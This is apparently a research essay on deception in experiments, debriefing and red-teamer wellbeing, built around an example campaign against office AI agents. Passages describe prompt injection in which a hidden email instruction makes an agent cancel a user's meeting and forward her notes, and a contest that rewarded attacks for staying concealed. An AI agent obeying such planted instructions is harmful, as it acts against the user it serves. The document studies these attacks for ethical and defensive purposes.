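*To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) reports the most direct test. The researchers got permission to break the rule against deception at the Berkeley laboratory and recruited 261 people, mostly students, for a trust game. One player received $20 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. In the instructions, the researchers told everyone that their partner was another person in the session. This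 was true for 132 participants, but the other 129 played against a computer that imitated human players. While those 129 waited for their cheques, the researchers told them about the computer and asked for permission to use their data, which they all gave.

Two to three weeks later, all 261 received an invitation to a new study from a researcher whose name they did not know, with $10 on top of the usual earnings. The return rate was 51 per cent in the deceived group and 58 per cent among the others. The difference is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of deception runs from a 5-point rise in the return rate to a 19-point fall.

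The average also combines different results for women and men. Only 43 per cent of deceived women returned, against 66 per cent of the other women. Among men the pattern was reversed, with 65 per cent of the deceived returning and 48 per cent of the rest, though this difference was weaker. Jamison and colleagues made many comparisons, so some differences could have arisen by chance. After they corrected for this, only the result for women remained significant. They had not predicted it and offered no explanation, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a recruitment policy on it.

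Another of their results matters more for contests. A random draw decided which round of the trust game counted for payment, and the last round usually paid least. Among participants paid for the last round, 40 per cent of those who had been deceived returned, compared with 62 per cent of those who had not. Among everyone else, deception made no difference (56 against 57 per cent). Jamison and colleagues suggest that deceived participants who drew the last round may have wondered whether the researchers had rigged the payment too. The result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the explanation is plausible. Most entrants to a prize contest win nothing, so an organiser who admits to one lie will leave many disappointed people wondering whether there were others.

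Those who returned played three more games, this time without deception. The researchers expected people they had deceived about a partner to doubt that their new partners were real, and so to share and cooperate less. Neither happened in the sample as a whole. When given $20 that they could share with a stranger, the deceived participants kept $14.92 on average and the others kept $14.58. In a game that rewards betraying a cooperative partner, 68 per cent of the deceived participants and 65 per cent of the others chose betrayal.

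The deceived participants differed from the others in a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles, which the researchers had included as a control because it involved no partner. Nine of the 65 deceived participants (14 per cent) switched back and forth in a way that made no sense, compared with two of the 77 others (3 per cent). Jamison and colleagues think the deceived participants had stopped taking the research seriously. They also acknowledge that people who had not understood the deception may have been more willing to return, and might have found the gambles confusing as well. When they showed their findings to psychologists and economists, both groups thought the data supported what they already believed.

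Other tests have found weaker effects. Barrera and Simpson published a similar study from a social psychology laboratory in 2012. Charness and colleagues report that deception in that study changed participants' beliefs about researchers' use of deception but not their behaviour in later experiments. In 2015 Krawczyk sent prospective participants messages designed to reduce their suspicion. The messages affected how much mistrust people reported but not how they behaved.

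Krasnow and colleagues (2019) compared suspicious and trusting participants in four common economic tasks and found no reliable differences. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* reports their estimate that, given the data, no effect was over 30 times likelier than an effect. Participants' current suspicion was also unrelated to whether researchers had deceived them before. Krasnow and colleagues concluded that it might be time to end the ban. But they measured existing suspicion rather than inducing it, and people who had given up on experiments after a bad experience presumably did not take part.

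These studies suggest that mild deception makes people more suspicious but has little effect on the behaviour of those who come back. It may also deter some people from coming back. This gives the economists' rule some support, but less than one would expect given how firmly they enforce it.

The main gap for a contest organiser is that Jamison and colleagues lied to participants about the partner but not about the money. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when people find out that the rules for winning were false. Their participants were also mostly students with an hour to spare, whereas a good red-teamer may spend dozens of hours on one contest and have others to choose from.

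### What participants count as deception

Economists disagree about practices that fall between an outright lie and a simple omission. Charness and colleagues asked 756 researchers and 445 students to rate how deceptive seven of these practices were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The students came from the volunteer lists of economics laboratories at Santa Barbara, Arizona and Nottingham.

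Researchers gave their highest rating, 5.3, to presenting actors or computers as fellow participants. They gave their second highest, 4.8, to instructions that the experimenter expects people to misread, such as calling a draw "random" when the odds are 75 to 25 and the study depends on people assuming even odds. Students rated both lower, at 4.2 and 4.3. Students gave their highest rating, 4.5, to experiments outside the laboratory in which people do unpaid work without knowing they are being studied, which researchers rated near the bottom of their list, at 3.2. An organiser who asks only fellow professionals what is acceptable could therefore overlook something that participants particularly dislike.

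Krawczyk (2019), in *What should be regarded as deception in experimental economics?*, surveyed 143 researchers and about 400 Warsaw undergraduates about practices that might count as deception. The students were more tolerant than the researchers, but the two groups ranked the practices in much the same order. The rankings may have agreed partly because he did not ask about people who are unaware that they are in a study. Both groups thought false statements were worse than omissions, and thought deception was worse if it affected how people behave or whether they would take part again.

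The survey by Charness and colleagues also casts doubt on whether laboratories have the reputation that the ban is meant to protect. Only 27 per cent of the students knew that their laboratory had a no-deception policy, and only 21 per cent believed that it never deceived anyone. A quarter said they would take part less often if they learned that it had deceived them, while the rest said they would come as often as before or more often. The students who answered were probably more forgiving than those who ignored the email. Even so, many participants evidently take part without the trust that economists think the ban has created. Charness and colleagues recommend telling participants about the policy, which takes almost no effort.

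### Red-teaming practices on the same scale

None of these surveys covered red teaming, but several practices that organisers use or might use resemble those in the survey by Charness and colleagues. The table matches each practice with its closest counterpart in that survey and gives the average ratings. Only the first is a documented contest practice, and the others are plausible cases.

| Red-teaming practice | Closest practice in the survey | Researchers | Students | Degree of deception |
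|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the models' names and saying so | None | No rating | No rating | None |
| Changing the model without notice | Announcing ten more rounds after saying there would be ten | 3.9 | 4.2 | Slight, unless the rules promised a fixed target |
| Misdescribing what counts as success | Instructions that people will predictably misread | 4.8 | 4.3 | Serious, because prizes depend on it |
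| Having a person pose as an agent, or an agent as a person | Actors or computers presented as fellow participants | 5.3 | 4.2 | Serious |
| Staging a victim | Actors or computers presented as fellow participants | 5.3 | 4.2 | Most serious, because it can also cause distress |

Replacing model names with aliases doesn't mislead entrants, because they can see that the organiser is withholding the names. In the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the platform also gave each entrant a different random set of aliases, which made the default target effectively random.

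An unannounced change of model is harder to judge. An entrant may spend an evening refining an attack that fails the next morning because the organiser has replaced the target. If the rules allowed for this, she was unlucky. If they didn't cover it, she probably assumed that the target would stay the same, and Ortmann and Hertwig warn that violating such assumptions can make people suspicious even when nobody has lied. Economists who answered the survey suggested handling the similar problem of surprise rounds by announcing at the start that the study has several parts.

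Misdescribed success criteria should rank as worse than ambiguous instructions do in the survey, because they determine who gets paid. In the injection contest, an attack usually had to stay hidden as well as work. Software scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with 7 as the threshold. An organiser could keep such a threshold secret without deceiving anyone. But if it told entrants that only the harmful action mattered, and then rejected attacks that left traces in the reply, it would be lying about the prize. Charness and colleagues included nothing so blatant in their seven practices, but they mention related surveys from 2015 in which most respondents agreed that a ban on deception should cover failing to make promised payments.

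If a person poses as an agent, a red-teamer's successes provide no evidence about the agent, and any prize for them rests on a false description of the task. The person posing is also at risk, because red-teamers type threats and abuse that they would never send to a human being. Some red-teamers would be ashamed to learn that someone had been reading these messages. The reverse case, in which an agent poses as a human colleague, is close to what Jamison and colleagues did. This deception probably does little harm in a short game, but it may hurt a role-player who has confided in the colleague for two weeks.

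An organiser might stage a victim by having an employee write to a red-teamer, posing as a stranger whose savings the agent has just given away, to see whether the red-teamer reports it. The economists' surveys are of limited help here because they did not cover distress. Staging can also lead people to doubt real emergencies, which Ortmann and Hertwig illustrate with a case that MacCoun and Kerr published in 1987. A participant in a psychology experiment had a real epileptic seizure, and three of the five others present later said they had thought the experimenter was staging it. Red-teamers who have learned that organisers invent victims may likewise ignore a real one, and a campaign with live email may well have real victims.

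### Contests, employees and role-players

The economists' argument applies best to repeated prize contests. Entrants move between organisers and talk to each other, and they put in unpaid hours because they believe the rules about winning. They can also catch a lie more easily than students in a laboratory, who can rarely check their instructions. Over thousands of submissions, entrants will soon notice a pattern of rejections that the published criteria do not explain.

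Realism is a good reason to keep the target and its defences secret, since real attackers get no honest description of the systems they attack, but it doesn't justify lying about the prize. A criminal who steals a password knows what he has gained, while a red-teamer relies on the organiser's word about her reward. If she doubts it, she will try less hard than the criminal would.

The evidence makes a strict rule of honesty about payoffs sensible, because organisers lose so little by following it, but it doesn't support a ban on everything that the surveyed economists call deceptive. Contest organisers should state truthfully what counts as success, how they judge it and what they pay, and should say what kinds of things they are keeping secret. An argument that the economist Alvin Roth made in a 2001 reply to Ortmann and Hertwig suggests doing this early. Roth pointed out that psychology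 students would go on learning about famous deceptions even if psychologists stopped deceiving people, so one more lie does less harm to psychology than to economics. Similarly, a contest organiser has more to lose by deceiving entrants who still believe its rules than entrants who already expect tricks.

The economists' argument against deception is much weaker for employees. They are paid a salary whether or not an attack succeeds, so they don't need to believe in a prize before they start work. They also can't easily stay away, so good attendance doesn't show that they trust the company. A company that deceives its employees mostly damages their trust in the company itself, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. A visiting researcher lacks that reason. Contractors who test agents for several laboratories are more like contest entrants, because if one client deceives them, they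 will be suspicious of the next.

The economists' reason is weaker still for role-players whom an organiser hires once, for a fixed fee, from the general public. The ten in the example campaign are paid the same whatever they believe about the study, and so few people are unlikely to spoil recruitment for anyone else. The case against misleading them rests instead on their right to choose and on possible distress. The economists' reason would apply more strongly if the company had recruited them through a university's volunteer list or an online panel that other researchers also use, since those researchers would then have to deal with any suspicion the deception created.

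The company has to be more careful with its 40 red-teamers. If it pays them by the day, a vague rule about what counts as success will cause arguments but little loss. If it also offers a bonus for each successful attack, they will decide how hard to try based on whether they expect the company to pay it, and some of them may work for another organiser a month later.

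## Does debriefing repair what deception does?

Most defences of deception in research assume that it is temporary and that participants are no worse off once the researcher tells them the truth. The British military coined the word "debriefing" for the questioning of Royal Air Force pilots after missions in the Second World War. According to Miketta's *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (2018), Milgram was the first psychologist to use it in print, in 1964, when he answered Baumrind by pointing to what he had done for his participants after each session.

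In 1976 the psychologist David Holmes divided debriefing into two tasks. Dehoaxing means convincing participants that what the researcher told them was false. Desensitising means helping them deal with what they have learned about themselves from their own behaviour. Dehoaxing a man who took part in Milgram's experiment meant convincing him that the shocks were fake, but it could not change the fact that he had been willing to give them.

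### Correcting the false belief

Dehoaxing, in which the researcher tells participants how they were deceived, can fail to correct the beliefs that the deception created. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. Regardless of their answers, some participants were told that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. The experimenter then explained that she had assigned the scores at random before they started. Participants given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than those given low scores did. In the second experiment, observers who watched the whole session, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions of the participant's ability.

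A likely reason is that people start explaining a result as soon as they hear it. A student with a low score may recall that she has often misjudged her friends, and she still has that memory after she learns the score was false. Ross and colleagues therefore tried what they called process debriefing, in which the experimenter also told participants about this tendency. This generally removed their mistaken beliefs about themselves. In 2007 the psychologists McFarland, Cheam and Buehler had success with a simpler addition, telling people that the test was bogus as well as the score.

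Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, measured how long a false belief lasts after an ordinary debriefing. Students watched a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet from a man's bag while a woman in a grey jacket distracts him. Leading questions then suggested to some of them that the thief had taken a camera and that the jacket was red. In the first study, with 373 students, a research assistant told the misled students that the questions had contained false information and explained why. Five days later, 75 per cent of those who had accepted that the jacket was red still did, as did 63 per cent of those who had accepted that the thief took a camera.

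The second study, with 439 students, compared the usual debriefing with no debriefing and with an enhanced version. The enhanced version explained how memory errors arise, assured students that such errors are normal, and named one of the two false details, the camera. The table shows the percentage of students who had accepted each false detail and still accepted it about a week later.

| False detail | No debriefing | Usual debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
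|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named) | 77 | 78 | 74 |
| Stolen camera (named only in the enhanced version) | 76 | 65 | 18 |

The enhanced debriefing worked only on the detail it named, the camera. The rest of the explanation did not help with the jacket, and Greenspan and Loftus did not test whether naming the camera would have been enough on its own. Students could not tell how well their debriefing had worked. Both debriefed groups rated it 4.4 out of 5 on average for explaining what had really happened in the study.

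Studies in which every participant heard exactly what was false have had better results. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) persuaded many of 123 adults that they had got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five, by mixing the invented story with true ones from a relative. By the end of two interviews, 17 said they remembered the event and another 64 believed it had happened without remembering it. The interviewer then asked them to guess which story was false, revealed the answer, and explained slowly and sympathetically how memory can go wrong. Immediately afterwards, only eight of the 123 still believed they had got lost. Thirteen still remembered it, but most of them knew the memory was false. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) had found the same pattern in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, after showing people doctored videos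 of themselves.

A plausible falsehood is harder to correct. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) had people read invented news stories about COVID-19, told them immediately afterwards which stories were false, and questioned 1,547 of them again a week later. On average, belief in the stories had fallen. But after a second correction, 11.5 per cent still remembered and believed a story linking the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to the data firm Cambridge Analytica, compared with 1.8 per cent for a story about chilli peppers and the virus. Greene and Murphy also cite a finding that fewer than a quarter of recent papers on misinformation reported giving participants a specific correction.

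The role-player whose meeting disappeared believes, falsely but very plausibly, that she pressed the wrong button. If the organiser tells her on the last day that it staged some of the problems, but not which ones, she may well go on believing that she made a mistake.

### Bad feelings that outlast the explanation

Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily remove the feelings that came with it. *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (Smith and Richardson, 1983) presents the best-known evidence that debriefing helps with those feelings, a survey of 464 undergraduates who had taken part in psychology experiments during the term. Deceived students rated their experience more highly than the others did, and a good debriefing seemed to remove the harm that some students felt they had suffered.

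Rubin objected in 1985 that the survey could not support such reassurance. Smith and Richardson replied in *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception* that they had studied students' overall impressions of a term's research, not the effects of particular procedures. This is a fair defence, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the survey. Students who remembered a good debriefing may have been in better-run experiments, with kinder staff throughout.

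Miketta tested particular procedures in eight experiments at Saarland University in Germany, and her results are much less comforting. In five of them, some participants received fake negative feedback that threatened their self-esteem. Debriefing did not undo the damage, which lasted a day or longer. In two others, participants played a computer game of catch in which simulated players stopped throwing them the ball. The kind of debriefing that had worked for McFarland and colleagues made no significant difference to participants' mood, and some effects lasted for several hours.

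The remaining experiment involved no deception. Participants watched very distressing film clips, and their stress symptoms fell sharply over three weeks but had not quite disappeared by the end. Telling them the truth afterwards could not help, because they had no false belief to correct. The same will be true of red-teamers who have spent two weeks reading violent text.

Miketta's findings are compatible with the survey, since people can feel worse after an experiment and still value it, as Finney's participants did. A day's low mood is a small harm, and an ethics board might reasonably accept it. But the board should count that harm when assessing the study, rather than assume that debriefing will undo it.

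Debriefing can also hurt people who felt fine beforehand. Mills (1976), in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception*, warned that the explanation may itself do harm unless the researcher gives it with great care. For instance, a participant who ignored a staged cry for help may have thought nothing of it until the researcher told her what the study was about.

### What Milgram told his participants, and when

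Milgram's published accounts describe a friendly meeting between each participant and the unharmed learner at the end of the session. The psychologist Gina Perry studied his archive at Yale and interviewed former participants for her book *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012). She concluded that most of the roughly 780 participants across all versions of the experiment left the laboratory without being told that the shocks were fake. Milgram was still recruiting in the same town and feared that word would spread. He mailed participants a report with the full explanation in the summer of 1962, almost a year after the August 1961 sessions. One man wrote to Milgram that he had checked the local newspaper's death notices for two weeks, looking for the learner's name.

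Milgram's 1964 account comes closest to a reply. He acknowledged that what he told people had varied between versions of the experiment, but said that everyone was at least told that the learner had received no dangerous shocks. This may be true, and it would have spared most participants the worst fear. It still left them with a milder false belief, that they had given a man painful shocks against his will. Milgram chose this kind of dehoaxing for the sake of his data.

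### Debriefing as accountability

In a 2008 article with John Gluck, Wendler and Miller, who proposed authorised deception, argued that deceiving someone is a wrong that needs justifying, and that even researchers with a good justification must answer for it to the person they deceived. On this view, researchers owe participants a debriefing even when it seems unlikely to do any good. It involves explaining the deception and the reasons for it, apologising, and offering participants the chance to withdraw their data.

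The apology is the most contestable of these, because a researcher who thinks the deception was right and plans to deceive someone else the next morning may seem insincere when she says sorry. But people often apologise for things they would do again, such as breaking a promise to meet a friend because a child fell ill. Such an apology acknowledges that the other person had a claim. When the deception was authorised, the researcher owes less of an apology but still owes a full explanation.

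This account explains why debriefing matters even when participants have nothing to recover from. It also limits the excuse that the truth would only upset them. The American Psychological Association's 1982 guidance, reproduced in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, allowed researchers to delay or withhold an explanation for scientific or humane reasons, but those who did so took on a special responsibility to monitor the research and make sure that participants came to no harm. They should have at least that duty, because they have decided what participants may know about their own experience.

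### Secrets, embarrassment and malicious roles

Red teaming adds a reason to delay debriefing that psychologists rarely have. If the agent is already on sale and the organiser explains exactly how a hidden instruction took it over, a role-player could repeat the explanation to someone who uses it against customers. Ordinary security flaws in software pose the same problem, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for them, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. Protecting people outside the study is a better reason for silence than Milgram had.

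But the organiser can tell the woman what happened to her without revealing much about how, because it is already public knowledge that hidden instructions can hijack an agent. She needs to know that an attack cancelled her meeting and sent her notes to a stranger, but not how the attack was worded or why it got past the agent's defences. The main risk of a leak is her own mailbox, which may still contain the malicious email, and the organiser can prevent this by taking back the study accounts on the last day. She also needs a date when she will be told the rest. A promise to tell her once the weakness is fixed isn't enough, because developers can make hidden instructions less effective but may never stop them completely.

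Role-players may also learn from the debriefing that they were easy to fool. They then need desensitising, which Holmes suggested doing either by pointing out that the situation caused their behaviour or by pointing out that the behaviour was not unusual. The organiser should offer either explanation only if it is true. It can honestly say that the red-teamers designed their attacks to leave no trace and that the agent reported no problems, but it should not say that hardly anyone noticed if seven of the ten did. As in process debriefing, it can also warn people that they may still feel careless after they know the facts.

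The organiser could also give participants something useful. *Debriefing in Deceptive Research* proposes a longer session that teaches deceived participants how the relevant tricks work and how to recognise them. Half an hour of this teaching would be worthwhile in itself for people who will go on using office agents. The organiser should also correct the impressions of anyone, especially a manager, who saw a role-player apparently make a mistake, because observers in the 1975 experiments kept their impressions too.

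Red-teamers have been told the truth about the campaign, so there is less to dehoax. They may still be left with the experience of having been good at acting maliciously for two weeks, or of having enjoyed it. Exercises for leaving the role belong with the other protections for red-teamers, but the debriefing can tell them what their attacks did to the people affected. A red-teamer who never hears this may imagine something much worse than a missed meeting, or no harm at all.

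### A two-stage debriefing for the example campaign

The table gives a draft debriefing for the ten role-players. It assumes that the organiser has already debriefed anyone who was visibly upset during the two weeks, without waiting for the last day.

| | Last day | When the company has fixed the weakness, or after 90 days at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| What the organiser explains | That the study also tested security, and why it did not say so; every attack that affected this person, with its date and result; who received her messages | How the attacks worked, why the agent obeyed, what the company has changed and what the study found |
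| What it holds back | The wording of the attacks and the flaw they used | Only the exact wording, if the flaw is still open |
| What she can withdraw | Recordings, messages and interview answers, without losing any pay | The same material, before the company publishes anything |
| What the company keeps regardless | A technical record of the attack and the agent's actions, with her content removed | The same record |

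A member of staff should go through the last-day explanation with each person individually, because a general statement to the group would repeat the weakness of the usual debriefing. For the woman with the missing meeting it might run like this:

> On the fourth day, someone we had hired sent your agent an email with hidden instructions that made it cancel your meeting and forward your notes. You did not press a wrong button. We wanted to tell you sooner, and we are sorry that we didn't. We can't yet tell you how the instructions got through, because other people's agents have the same fault, but we will write to you by 1 March whether or not we have fixed it.

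The organiser should offer withdrawal twice because the permission a participant gives on the last day covers only what she knew then. Ethics boards already ask for something similar on a smaller scale. Centenary College's *Debriefing Guidelines*, for example, call for letting participants withdraw recordings, and possibly leave the study altogether, once they know its true purpose. The company can't give up its knowledge that the attack worked, since its customers depend on the repair, and it should say so before anyone signs up. It can remove the participant's letters and notes from the technical record. It should delete private documents that red-teamers received whether or not she asks.

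Few people are likely to withdraw after the debriefing. Nine of the 389 students who completed Greenspan and Loftus's first study did, as did five of 448 in the second and nobody in the shopping-centre study. But in a group of ten, even two withdrawals matter, particularly if the people who withdraw are those who feel most foolish. If three of the ten noticed an attack and two of the other seven withdraw, the share who noticed rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent. The company should report how many people withdrew so that readers can allow for this.

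About a week after the last day, someone should telephone each role-player and ask what she now thinks happened. Greene and colleagues had a researcher who had not conducted the interviews send their follow-up survey, so that participants would feel less need to please. The organiser can likewise choose a caller who did not run the sessions. The caller should ask the woman why her meeting disappeared rather than whether the explanation was clear, because Greenspan and Loftus's students were satisfied with a debriefing that had mostly failed. If she still thinks she must have pressed something, the caller can go through the explanation with her again.

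## What harm does red teaming do to red-teamers, and what protects them?

Debriefing can do little for red-teamers because they already know what they are attacking and why. If the work harms them, the harm comes from what they read, what they have to imagine and write, and how long they do it.

Some red-teamers say the work has harmed them, but the studies so far don't show how common this is. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop, noted that few studies, if any, had looked at red teaming itself. The evidence therefore has to come partly from other occupations, above all from content moderators, who decide whether online posts break a site's rules. That evidence is also limited. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that had tried to measure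 or improve the wellbeing of people who review harmful content for a living, with little agreement on what to measure.

### What red-teamers report

In 2022 Anthropic published an early study of red teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and told them to make a chatbot behave badly, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). The workers also filled in wellbeing questionnaires, and they felt positive about the task, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025). This is reassuring about short sessions with a chatbot but less so about weeks of such work, and crowdworkers who hated the task could presumably have chosen another one.

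Two other testers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, gave a much darker account in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. In a passage that Pendse and colleagues quote, they describe a dead face swinging from a hand that grips its hair, and expect to remember it "for way too long". They also write that the work takes "a deep emotional toll". Their article shows that red teaming can distress people, but testers who write about the work in a newspaper are probably not typical.

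The most detailed study is *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which in the summer of 2023 surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red teaming, most of them alongside other content work. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then worked through it with the team. Two survey respondents kept going over past decisions outside working hours and felt guilty about them. Another could no longer watch programmes that involved violence or crimes against children.

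Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. They describe this as moral injury, lasting guilt or shame after doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. The interviews support this description for some people but don't show how many felt this way.

The harm appears milder in the survey averages than in the interviews. Respondents rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts scored 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. But these averages combine red-teamers with other respondents, and the red-teamers had much less exposure. Their median was 15 hours a week, in stretches of an hour and a half, while 61 per cent of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such content.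 Zhang and colleagues later presented their findings to 14 content workers in workshops. Of eleven problems, moral injury was among the three that these workers were least inclined to confirm, but only one of the workers was an AI tester.

Pendse and colleagues rely on this study and the *Globe* article when they write that red-teamers report nightmares, persistent guilt and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Red-teamers can experience these effects, but neither source shows that they usually do.

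### What surveys of content moderators add

Content moderators are easier to find than red-teamers, and researchers have surveyed them with standard clinical questionnaires. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Of the 188 who completed a ten-question measure of psychological distress, 34.6 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe range and only 6.9 per cent in the healthy range. Pendse and colleagues cite this survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1 per cent of moderators. That figure also includes people with low or mild distress, and is nearly three times the 34.6 per cent the survey found.

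Distressed moderators may have been keener to answer an open survey. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying a single international company, where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. The share with moderate to severe distress was lower, at 24.4 per cent. An earlier study using the same questionnaire found 17.2 per cent among students, so the moderators were somewhat worse off. Moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it weekly or less. Yet half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved, perhaps partly because the company had designed its support service around moderators' particular problems.

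Questionnaires also give higher rates of illness than clinicians' diagnoses do. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or gave technical support and did not expect to see distressing material. Five of the moderators passed the questionnaire's threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. With only 19 moderators in the sample, the true rate of the diagnosed disorder among moderators could be anywhere from near zero to about 26 per cent. The interviewers found a current mood disorder, such as depression, in three moderators and in none of the comparison group.

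It isn't clear that moderation caused these differences. Eleven moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with seven people in the larger comparison group, and Gauthier and colleagues did not examine anyone before they started the job. Moderators who spent more hours a day on distressing content also did not have significantly worse symptoms. But most moderators spent about four hours or less a day on it, so the study could hardly have detected the effect of a full day.

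These surveys suggest that a minority of red-teamers will be seriously distressed and that the risk grows with frequent exposure. The rates among full-time moderators may overstate the risk to part-time red-teamers, who see less of the material, but may understate it if writing vile material is worse than reading it.

### Does playing the attacker make it worse?

Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming interactional labour and distinguish it from content moderation. A moderator reviews what someone else has made, but a red-teamer has to think up the harm, write as someone who wanted it would, get the model to produce it, report the result, and start again. They expect this work to cause guilt and shame as well as fear, because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they do. For example, a red-teamer who is good at writing racist propaganda may start to wonder why she is good at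 it.

Their evidence comes mainly from people who did real harm. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. These findings support the idea that doing harm can be worse than seeing it. However, a red-teamer in a simulated contest harms no person or animal. Many slaughterhouse workers also have few other jobs open to them, while contest entrants choose to take part and can stop by closing the browser.

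Actors are a better comparison because, like red-teamers, they know that nobody is being hurt. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who took on their characters' thoughts or had nightmares about their characters' traumas. Others who played patients with depression for medical students began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. We can't tell from these cases how common such effects are among actors.

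*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) tests more directly the central assumption that people can be upset by harming someone they know to be unreal. In a virtual-reality room, 34 people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got an answer wrong in a word test. All of them knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her complain, demand to stop and finally slump forward. The other 11 met her briefly and then received her answers as text, with no protests.

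Of the 23 participants who could see the artificial victim, 12 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. When she failed to answer a question near the end, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before moving to the next shock, against 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute before the test to 78 by the end. People evidently still feel uncomfortable hurting a victim they know is artificial.

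Pendse and colleagues go further, saying that such experiments produce "extended states of distress" and that even the text group showed significant stress. Neither claim fits red teaming well. Slater and colleagues' test lasted about ten minutes, and they did not check participants for lasting effects afterwards. In the text group, the average heart rate rose from 78 to 82 beats per minute at the start of the test and fell to 79 by the end, which looks more like a response to starting an unfamiliar task than growing distress.

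Slater's experiment also didn't test written protests, the condition that matters most here. The woman in the text group never objected, so it is unclear whether such protests would have upset people. AI agents do answer back in text when a red-teamer bullies them, as Ash did when Alex pressed it for ever larger remedies in *Agents of Chaos*.

The best support for the argument from red-teamers themselves comes from a person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues, who preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". The output could be just as unpleasant either way, so coming up with the prompts seems to have been part of the burden.

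A fairly simple experiment could show whether attacking a model harms people more than reading the resulting transcripts. Researchers could have one group attack a model and show each transcript to a partner who only reads it. Both would see the same material, so any difference in mood or sleep over the following weeks would come from having produced it. The researchers would need about 64 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. Gray Swan's contests attract many times that number. Until someone runs such a study, it is reasonable to treat the extra harm from playing the attacker as plausible but of unknown size.

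### How attacks on agents differ

Most of this evidence concerns violent, sexual or hateful material, and attacks on agents usually contain much less of it. The red-teamers in the example campaign will mostly write emails in which they pretend to be a manager, a supplier or a colleague in trouble. Few of these emails are likely to cause intrusive mental images later.

Red-teamers have to practise manipulation, impersonation and fraud, often for hours and with small variations. The moderator surveys provide almost no evidence about the effects of this, since they measured exposure to distressing content, not practice at deceiving. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ethical hackers and military interrogators, whose jobs also require them to act against their values, may face similar conflicts. Those jobs seem a closer match than combat. The likely effects are unease at lying so fluently, cynicism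 about other people's messages, and boredom. Some people will enjoy the deception.

In a live campaign, red-teamers may do real harm, which changes their moral position. Suppose the red-teamer who cancelled the role-player's meeting learns that she spent ten days blaming herself. He can no longer reassure himself that it was only a machine, and the comparison with people who have done actual harm applies more to him, though on a much smaller scale. Limiting what an attack can reach therefore protects the red-teamer as well as everyone else.

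### The protections, and what supports them

None of the studies above tested a protection on red-teamers, so an organiser has to use protections from other fields. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each one.

| Protection | Best available support | Tested or borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Requests from content workers | Borrowed |
| Warnings | Requests from content workers | Borrowed |
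| Blurring and similar filters | Studies of people who review images and video | Tested elsewhere, little use for text |
| Time limits | Surveys that link exposure to distress and poor sleep | Borrowed, correlation only |
| Rotation | Practice in social work and other stressful jobs | Borrowed |
| Exercises for leaving a role | Practice in theatre | Borrowed |
| Peer support | Surveys of moderators | Borrowed, correlation only |
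| Counselling | Surveys of moderators, with mixed results | Borrowed, correlation only |
| Stopping rule | Behaviour in the virtual Milgram study | Borrowed, indirect |

**Choice of topics.** One worker in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggested asking recruits what they are comfortable with and offering other assignments. This takes little effort and draws on knowledge that only the red-teamer has. It matters particularly when an organiser wants people from a certain group to test for abuse of that group. Another interviewee wanted diverse teams, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. Red-teamers also need to be free to decline. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be in a position to refuse a request to red-team, so a manager who asks for volunteers in a meeting gives them little real choice.

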